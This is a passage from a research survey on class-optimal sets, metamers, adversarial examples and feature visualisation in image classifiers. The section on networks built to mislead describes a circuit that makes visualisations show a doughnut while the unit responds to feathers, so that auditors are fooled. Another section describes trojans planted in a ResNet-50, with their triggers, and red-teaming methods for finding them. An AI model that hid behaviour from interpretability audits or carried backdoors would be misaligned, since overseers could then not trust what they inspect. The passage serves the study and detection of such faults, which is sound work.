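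Blending z_n gradually from A's values to B's, with the logits fixed, gives a continuous path of images at constant loss. The class-optimal sets of an invertible network of this kind are also connected and free of holes over all real pixel values, by the same backward argument as for networks that never widen. Such a set can still contain images that look like every other class.

Balasubramanian and colleagues developed Level Set Traversal to find such images, the blind spots, in ordinary networks without an invertible design.

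### Why cross-entropy allows this

Jacobsen and colleagues explain the result with mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces the uncertainty about the label y. For an invertible network, the information in the image x splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The information that a network's outputs contain about the label has two parts. The first is the information in the logits, and the second is what the remaining outputs add once the logits are known. Training with cross-entropy increases only the first.

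Suppose there are ten equally common digits, so the label carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and the position of one bright pixel in each training image marks the correct digit. If the logits depend only on that pixel, they already carry all 3.32 bits. The digit's shape would also reveal the label on its own, but it adds no information beyond what the pixel provides. The network can therefore reach a loss close to zero without using the shape, and replacing a 3 with a 7 would not change its output as long as the marker pixel stayed in place.

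Jacobsen and colleagues built this dataset. A ResNet made no errors on the training images, but when they removed the marker pixel, it misclassified 73.8% of test images. With background textures as the extra clue, the error was 87.8% when the textures no longer matched the digits.

They also propose a different loss for invertible networks. They train a second classifier to predict the label from z_n, and train the main network to make that prediction fail, so that information about the class has to move into the logits. For an invertible network, this reduced the error without the marker pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%, and the error with mismatched textures from 73.7% to 60.0%. On ordinary digits, changing z_n after this training altered the handwriting style but not the digit. The method depends on the second classifier, because a weak one may miss class information that is still in z_n.

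The argument explains why ordinary training allows a network to ignore what people see in an image, but not which features a particular network will ignore.

### Digits changed within a certified limit

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that a defence against adversarial examples can cause this kind of error. Such defences assume that a change below some size ε never alters what people see. If ε is larger than the smallest change that makes people choose a different label for an image, a network that keeps its label for every change up to ε must disagree with people about some of the changed images. A better measure of distance would avoid this conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

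They tested this on MNIST with a network for which it is mathematically proven that, on 87% of the test digits, changing each pixel value by up to 0.4 cannot alter the correct label it assigns. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.4 is a large limit. With a limit of 0.5, every digit could be turned into the same uniform grey.

For each digit, an automated method searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then moved the original towards that image as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. At the limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

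On the 100 automated images, the certified network still gave the original label 96% of the time. Its agreement with people was 63% according to the paper's detailed results, or 60% according to the introduction. On the handmade images, its agreement with people was 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, which people no longer considered right. It doesn't guarantee the network's confidence, so the altered digits need not be class-optimal.

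Adversarial training had a similar effect. The table shows how often other networks agreed with people when people gave an automatically altered digit a new label.

| Network | A few pixels changed | Changes up to 0.3 | Changes up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, up to 0.3 per pixel value | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, straight-line distance up to 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

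Each column covers at most a few dozen images, and some of the changes exceed the limits used in training. But in a separate test, agreement with people fell as the training limit rose.

Regularities in the dataset allow a network to learn to ignore so much and still classify test digits well. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 barely affect this clue. Training on rotated and shifted digits made these clues less reliable and improved agreement with people, but networks trained against large changes still agreed with people less than the network with no defence did.

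Adversarial training therefore made metamers more recognisable but reduced agreement on altered digits. A metamer has to match a photograph in every activation of a layer, while an altered digit only has to keep its label. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work finding that adversarially trained networks rarely give nearly the same logits to images that people label differently. Belonging to a class-optimal set requires more than a label but less than a full match of the logits, so neither experiment directly predicts how adversarial training affects the set. Researchers could test this directly by having people label inputs with the same low loss from both kinds of network.

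The conflict may also be milder for photographs. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a straight-line distance of 19, while adversarial training on ImageNet has often limited changes to a distance of around 3.

### Guessing the network's label

Some experiments suggest that people and networks have more in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had labelled a set of pictures and asked them to guess the labels. Their eight experiments involved 1,800 people in total. The first four used 48 of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for AlexNet.

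When people chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from the other patterns, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time, and preferred it for 45 of the 48 patterns. They also tended to prefer its top-ranked label to its second, such as "bagel" to "pretzel" for a golden blob. The results were similar when Zhou and Firestone replaced the guessing task with the question "What is this?" and a list of 48 labels. People could even match some images of coloured static to their labels better than chance.

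Zhou and Firestone do not claim that people spontaneously recognise these images. They suggest that people distinguish between looking like a bagel and being one, while a classifier cannot because it has to choose the best available label. They also doubt that people could decipher very faint changes spread across a whole photograph. However, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that even subtle changes can affect people's judgements.

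### Problems with the forced choice

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object first to how Zhou and Firestone reported their results. Most of the main figures give the percentage of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which can be high even if each person rarely agrees. With 48 images and 48 labels, chance predicts one match, so two matches are enough to count as agreement. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Under these rules, about 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues therefore computed the mean share of images on which a participant chose the network's label.

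| Pictures and task | Chance | Participants above chance | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns: network's label or a random one | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| Evolved patterns: network's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 62% |
| Evolved patterns: guess the network's label from 48 | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Evolved patterns: "What is this?", 48 labels | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| Static: find the image for a label among eight | 12.5% | 81% | 29% |
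| Altered digits: nine possible answers | 11% | 89% | 16% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch: two labels | 50% | 87% | 73% |
| Objects with an altered surface: two labels | 50% | 83% | 60% |

With 48 labels, people's agreement with the network was almost five times the chance rate, but they still chose a different label about 90% of the time. All 335 participants in those two experiments agreed with the network on fewer than half the images.

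The second objection is that random wrong labels are often easy to rule out by colour or shape alone. Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten of the evolved patterns, with four labels for each. For half the participants, the three wrong labels were random, and mean agreement with the network was 49.8%. For the other half, the wrong labels also fitted the pattern. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Mean agreement in this group was 28.5%, barely above the chance rate of 25%. The network had over 99% confidence in its label with all 1,000 classes available.

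This second test is deliberately hard because the researchers chose incorrect labels that resemble the pattern, so people may still see something of the network's class in the image. Together, the results suggest that people can use the visible features to narrow the answer down to a group of classes, while the network uses them to rule out every class but one.

Agreement also depends on which images researchers choose. Replacing each pattern with another that the network assigned to the same class could lower agreement from well above chance to below chance. When Dujmović and colleagues used a gradient search to make new static images for AlexNet and ResNet-18, people matched labels to images only at the chance rate, and they did not do significantly better on any single image.

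Finally, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images on which ten networks mostly agreed. Two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but people offered closely fitting alternatives chose that label less often than chance. This result qualifies the link that Feather and colleagues found between recognition by other networks and recognition by people. Their comparison covered metamers ranging from near-copies of photographs to noise, while these 20 images were selected because they fool many networks at once. Agreement among networks can help screen metamers, but it does not prove that an image looks like the class to people.

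### Metamers shared by several networks

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to remove invariances peculiar to one network by generating images that match a photograph's activations in several networks at once. Their program takes ten steps toward a match in one network, moves on to the next, and repeats the cycle 4,000 times. They compared groups of convolutional networks and vision transformers, with and without adversarial training, and matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

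Metamers from the late layers of single networks, including the vision transformer ViT-B, remained unrecognisable. A group of four standard convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers, as did a group of adversarially trained convolutional networks, but a group of standard transformers did not. The findings for adversarially trained transformers are less clear, because the paper describes their metamers as natural-looking but poorly recognised in one place and as consistently recognisable in another.

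The recognition scores came from networks, not people. The correlation that Feather and colleagues found gives some reason to trust such scores, but Dujmović and colleagues showed that networks can agree on images that people label differently.

A shared metamer has to match the photograph in every network of the group, so it lies in the overlap of their sets of metamers. This overlap can exclude many unrecognisable images even if the individual sets stay the same. The result therefore suggests a way to find more recognisable inputs, but it does not suggest that newer networks have become more like people. For single networks, the gap that Feather and colleagues measured in 2023 was still present in 2025, though the architectures in this comparison date from 2022 or earlier.

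## What the set can show about a network's categories

Feature visualisation, which optimises an image to excite a chosen unit of a network, usually gives one picture per class or a few unconnected ones. Vrabel and colleagues propose finding many members of the class-optimal set and joining them by paths of low loss. A researcher could then follow a path from one kind of image to another and see which images along it the network assigns to the class. They present this as an extension of both single pictures and activation atlases, which arrange many synthetic pictures on a grid.

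The paper's only example with synthetic images from a trained network is the path in GoogLeNet between a picture that partly resembles a golf ball and a texture that does not resemble one. The paper leaves exploring the whole set to future work.

### What a full map would need

A map would need varied members of the set and paths between them. It would also need a record of the network's internal activations along each path, because a low loss shows that the network assigns an image to the class but not which features led it to do so. The map would need a measure of coverage as well, since a kind of image may be missing only because no search has found it.

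| Part of the map | Closest work | What that work leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Varied members | Olah and colleagues' diversity term; Suhail and colleagues' generators | A check that every image has a loss below δ |
| Paths | Vrabel and colleagues' paths between selected pairs | Paths among many kinds of member of one class |
| Activations along the paths | Feather and colleagues' layer-by-layer matching of single images | Measurements at successive points on a path |
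| Coverage | Fort and colleagues' random slices; Liu and colleagues' sampling | A reliable estimate for ImageNet-sized images at a small δ |

The existing paths also show little new between their ends. Every image on them is a cross-fade of the two end images with a faint pattern added, so the path from the golf ball to the texture contains no third kind of image that the network classifies as a golf ball.

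The activations along the path could show whether the features that support the label "golf ball" at one end also support it at the other. If those features faded out while others took over, the network would have two separate grounds for the label. If they stayed active all the way, the two images would differ mainly in ways that the network ignores.

It is also unclear how to check that such a map is right. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a check that works for internal activations. A small network predicts the next frame of a simulated car in a valley, and its activations for different car positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down the hill. Moving them in a straight line between positions produced garbled pictures along the way. These changes in the output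 confirmed that the curve represents the car's position. The output barely changes inside a class-optimal set, so researchers need another check there, such as whether the map helps people predict how the network will respond to new images.

### Several kinds of image for one class

A varied collection of members can already be useful without any paths. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, looked for the different kinds of image that excite a single class unit in CaffeNet. For each class they did the following:

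1. Run the network on the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and record the 4,096 activations of the layer before the logits.
2. Compress each list of activations to a point in a plane, so that photographs the network treats alike lie close together.
3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Start from this blurred average and raise the class's logit by gradient steps, with a smoothness penalty and random shifts.

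For "grocery store", the search produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. For "bow tie", it produced ties on a white background, on people and on cats. Such pictures can also show what a network associates with a class besides the object. When the search for "fishing reel" started from a picture of a fish, it added more fish and no reels, which suggests that fish alone raise the logit for "fishing reel".

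The method found ten kinds per class partly because the researchers chose the number of clusters by hand. It also starts only from averages of training photographs, so it is unlikely to find members that look like nothing in the training data.

CaffeNet's top labels for two of the "grocery store" pictures were "custard apple" and "fig". It therefore gave "grocery store" a probability below one half, so both pictures lie far outside the class-optimal set for that class. Nguyen and colleagues note that real photographs in this class often show rows of a single fruit, so the network may have learned to split its confidence between the store and the fruit.

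They also blended two training photographs from different clusters in eight intermediate proportions and started a search from each blend. The search often ended at one kind of image or the other, such as close-up ostrich heads against the sky or distant ostriches on grass, rather than at a hybrid.

This result shows only where that search tends to end, so it doesn't rule out a continuum. When Vrabel and colleagues penalised departures from the blended image, their optimised midpoints remained blends with near-zero loss. The two groups used different networks, so the comparison is not exact. Still, hybrids can belong to a class-optimal set even if an ordinary search moves away from them.

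In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues concluded from unrecognisable images that networks rely more on local features than on overall structure, but in 2016 they argued that networks also learn the global structure, details and context of objects. Unrecognisable and coherent images can both excite the same class unit, so a coherent image does not show that the network requires coherence. Rearranging the parts of a coherent image and measuring the loss again would test whether it does.

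### Equal outputs from different features

Two images can have the same output even if the network represents them differently. ResNet-50 computes its logits from 2,048 features in one linear step, z = Wh + b, where h is the list of features and W has 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns. A change v in the features leaves every logit the same if Wv = 0. This equation sets 1,000 conditions on 2,048 unknowns, so its solutions form a space of at least 1,048 dimensions. Adding the same constant to every logit also leaves the softmax probabilities the same, so there are at least 1,049 independent directions in which the features can change without changing the probabilities.

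ReLU limits how far the features can move in these directions. Each feature is an average of ReLU outputs over 49 positions in the image, so it cannot fall below zero. If m features are zero and have to stay there, at least 1,048 − m directions still leave the logits unchanged, but there may be none once m reaches 1,048.

Suppose, for example, that one feature, a, responds to dimples and another, g, responds to grass. Suppose also that the logit for "golf ball" exceeds the only other logit by 2a + 2g.

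| Dimples (a) | Grass (g) | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 0.0003 |

All three inputs belong to the class-optimal set at δ = 0.001, although one has no dimples and another has no grass. In the first row, dimples can be replaced with grass, but grass can't be replaced with dimples because g is already zero.

The features can also change gradually from the first row to the last without changing the loss. More generally, the feature lists with a loss of at most δ form a convex set, for the same reason that a linear classifier's class-optimal set is convex. The straight line between any two of these lists therefore stays in the set, even if the two share no active features. So a low-loss path between two images is not evidence that the network represents them in the same way.

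The calculation does not show which feature lists real images can produce, because the earlier layers may never output some of them. Jacobsen and colleagues experimented with ResNet-152, whose last step has the same dimensions, and produced images with different content but nearly the same logits. Their experiment did not establish whether the final features also differed. That would require comparing them directly.

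### Whether optimised images explain photographs

Visualisations are only useful for explaining how a network classifies photographs if the network processes visualisations and photographs similarly. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), using Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. They made feature visualisations for the class units and compared each layer's activations for these images with its activations for photographs of the same class. They measured similarity by rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes.

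The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualisation of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of aeroplanes do. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

Some difference in the early layers is expected, since optimised images have unusual colours and textures. But the low scores extended into middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units that respond to parts of objects. The main comparison covers only one network and one visualisation method, so scores might be higher with other constraints on the search.

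The result is a problem for anyone who uses an optimised image to explain how a network processes a photograph. If both the photograph and the optimised image have a loss below δ, it also shows that the class-optimal set includes inputs that produce nearly the same output through different internal processing. Repeating the comparison at many points on a path from a photograph to a synthetic member of the set would show where the processing changes and how abruptly.

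Optimisation can also push a unit far beyond its normal range. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for a model that predicts brain activity from the activations of a vision network. Their images for a face-selective brain region raised its predicted response about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. They see these images as adversarial "super-stimuli" rather than typical examples. For a classifier, researchers could reduce this problem by keeping only members whose logits fall within the range that photographs produce.

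### Networks built to mislead

The difference between photographs and optimised images also makes deliberate deception possible. Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit of six units whose final unit responds to feathers in photographs, although its visualisation shows a doughnut. One of the six is a small classifier trained to tell photographs from visualisations, and it classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. It blocks the doughnut unit's signal when the input is a photograph and the feather unit's signal when the input is a visualisation.

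Copying the circuit across the last layer exchanged the visualisations of all the classes, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, adding units that stayed inactive on natural images made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly identical visualisations without changing the accuracy.

In a network altered in the first way, the class-optimal set for "feather" may contain optimised pictures of another class. An accurate map of the set could then mislead anyone who used it to predict how the network treats photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise outside auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on feature visualisation. They do not know whether such tampering will become realistic.

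They also prove limits on what visualisation can show in honest networks. A visualisation approximates the input at which a unit responds most strongly, or least strongly. Suppose the unit computes one of these functions of two pixel values x and y between 0 and 1:

f₁ = 0.9x + 0.1y  and  f₂ = 0.1x + 0.9y

The functions f₁ and f₂ both have their maximum, 1, at (1, 1) and their minimum, 0, at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. At (1, 0), however, f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1, so the visualisations do not show whether the response there is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem affects neural networks in general, as well as several simpler types of function.

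A complete map of a class-optimal set would contain far more information than these two points, because it would show for every input whether the loss is at most δ. It would not show how the network treats inputs with a higher loss, which include many ordinary photographs of the class.

### Patterns that mean nothing to people

A texture that people cannot recognise may still contain features that a network uses on photographs. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made the case for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a pattern a non-robust feature if it helps to predict the correct class but a small change to the image can reverse its effect. Their main experiment worked as follows:

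1. Alter each training photograph slightly so that a trained network assigns it to a different class.
2. Give the photograph that class as its new label, although people still see the original object.
3. Train a new network on these images alone.
4. Test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network classified the test photographs correctly far more often than chance. The visible objects in its training images did not help it learn the correct labels, so it must have learned from the faint patterns. Those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs, or they would not have helped in the test.

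The result from Ilyas and colleagues does not contradict the one from Geirhos and colleagues. A network can use faint patterns to classify photographs and still process a heavily optimised image in an unusual way. The experiments also differed in that Ilyas and colleagues made small changes to photographs, while Geirhos and colleagues studied images optimised from noise.

It is therefore an open question whether the golf-ball texture contains a non-robust feature of real golf balls. One test would be to add patterns from many such textures to unrelated photographs, label the photographs "golf ball" and train a new network on them. If the new network then recognised real golf balls, the patterns would carry information about the class. A negative result would be harder to interpret. Networks often fail to recognise metamers made for another network, so some patterns may affect only the network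 used to produce them.

### Finding planted faults

A practical way to test synthetic images is to hide a fault in a network and see whether the images help people find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, four of each of three types. A trojan is an association, learned during training, between a trigger in the image and a wrong label.

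| Type | Example of trigger and label | Training images changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji: "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | Jellybean texture on a piggy bank: "ruler" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork in the scene: "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

The researchers compared nine methods for finding the triggers, seven from earlier work and two of their own. For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. None generally worked for the style trojans, although most of those trojans had very high success rates.

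The results depended heavily on how the program represented an image. Visualising the class unit was among the worst methods with a Fourier parametrisation, but among the best when a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, much as in Nguyen and colleagues' evolved images. Both used the same classifier and class unit, so a trigger missing from one collection of optimised images may still be easy to find in another.

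Visualising inner units that strongly affect the class was less useful than visualising the class unit itself. The other three leading methods search for a patch that makes the classifier assign many different photographs to the class. Two use an image generator to make the patch, and the third selects patches from natural images. These methods may work better for trojans than a search for whole images, because the trigger has to work in many scenes.

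*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on the same trojans. The best earlier method had helped people identify 49% of them. Yun's team set a new record with an improved patch generator.

The organisers also asked entrants to find four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) by any method. Two of the five entries, one from Yun's team and one from Angus Nicolson, found all four. Nicolson's program used no synthetic images and instead measured how sensitive a class is to concepts described in words. Both methods compared the network with one that had no trojans, and such a network may not be available when someone looks for unknown faults.

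Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow submitted the entry closest to exploring a class-optimal set. They optimised whole images for each class, with weak constraints and a diversity term, and found three of the four secret triggers. They used cosine similarity because they had noticed that raising the logit tended to hide trojans behind the class's stronger features. The ordinary features still often dominated the images. They expect that capturing trojans reliably would take larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity term.

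These tests may be easier than finding real faults because, as Casper and colleagues point out, training on planted triggers tends to create unusually strong associations. People also chose from a list that always contained the right answer. But a poor result on 12 trojans does not show that a method is useless for other purposes.

### Predicting which images excite a unit

Natural photographs are a simple baseline for judging synthetic images. If a few photographs that strongly excite a unit explain it better than synthetic ones do, the extra work of optimisation needs another justification. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in one experiment with 10 participants and another with 23.

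Participants saw reference images for a feature map in Inception-V1 (a group of units that respond to the same feature at different positions) and chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images, 92% with natural ones, and close to chance (50%) with none. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images than with synthetic ones.

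Experts did no better than other participants, and natural images also helped more than synthetic ones for feature maps that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations. The task somewhat favours natural images because the new images were photographs too. But applications usually involve photographs, so this is a reasonable test of usefulness. It provides little evidence about whether synthetic images are better for predicting responses to unusual inputs.

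Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026) found a flaw in a common version of this test, which shows reference images that excite the unit alongside others that barely excite it. They replaced the strongly exciting images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain little information about the feature. Participants' accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Participants could apparently rule out one answer by working out what the feature was not.

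This affects comparisons between networks. An earlier study reported 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but the transformer's score is further above its baseline. The flaw may also have raised some of Borowski and colleagues' scores. It matters less in their condition with a single strongly exciting image and no weakly exciting ones, where participants scored 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a natural one.

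Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Each feature is meant to represent one concept. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. In the table, a location score of 50 is chance, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were.

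| Network | Location score | Agreement | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are newer, general-purpose networks, and people understood their features less well than those of ViT-B, which is similar in size. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest location score and the lowest agreement. Confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether a person has understood a feature.

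Participants always saw a synthetic image together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature responded, so the experiment does not show what the synthetic image contributed. Its method of choosing features could still help map a class-optimal set. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers selected the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction. Repeating this at successive points on a low-loss path would show whether the label depends on the same features throughout. Goodfire warns, however, that sparse autoencoders can split one continuous structure into many features that seem unrelated, so a change in the top three features would not by itself prove that the network had switched concepts.
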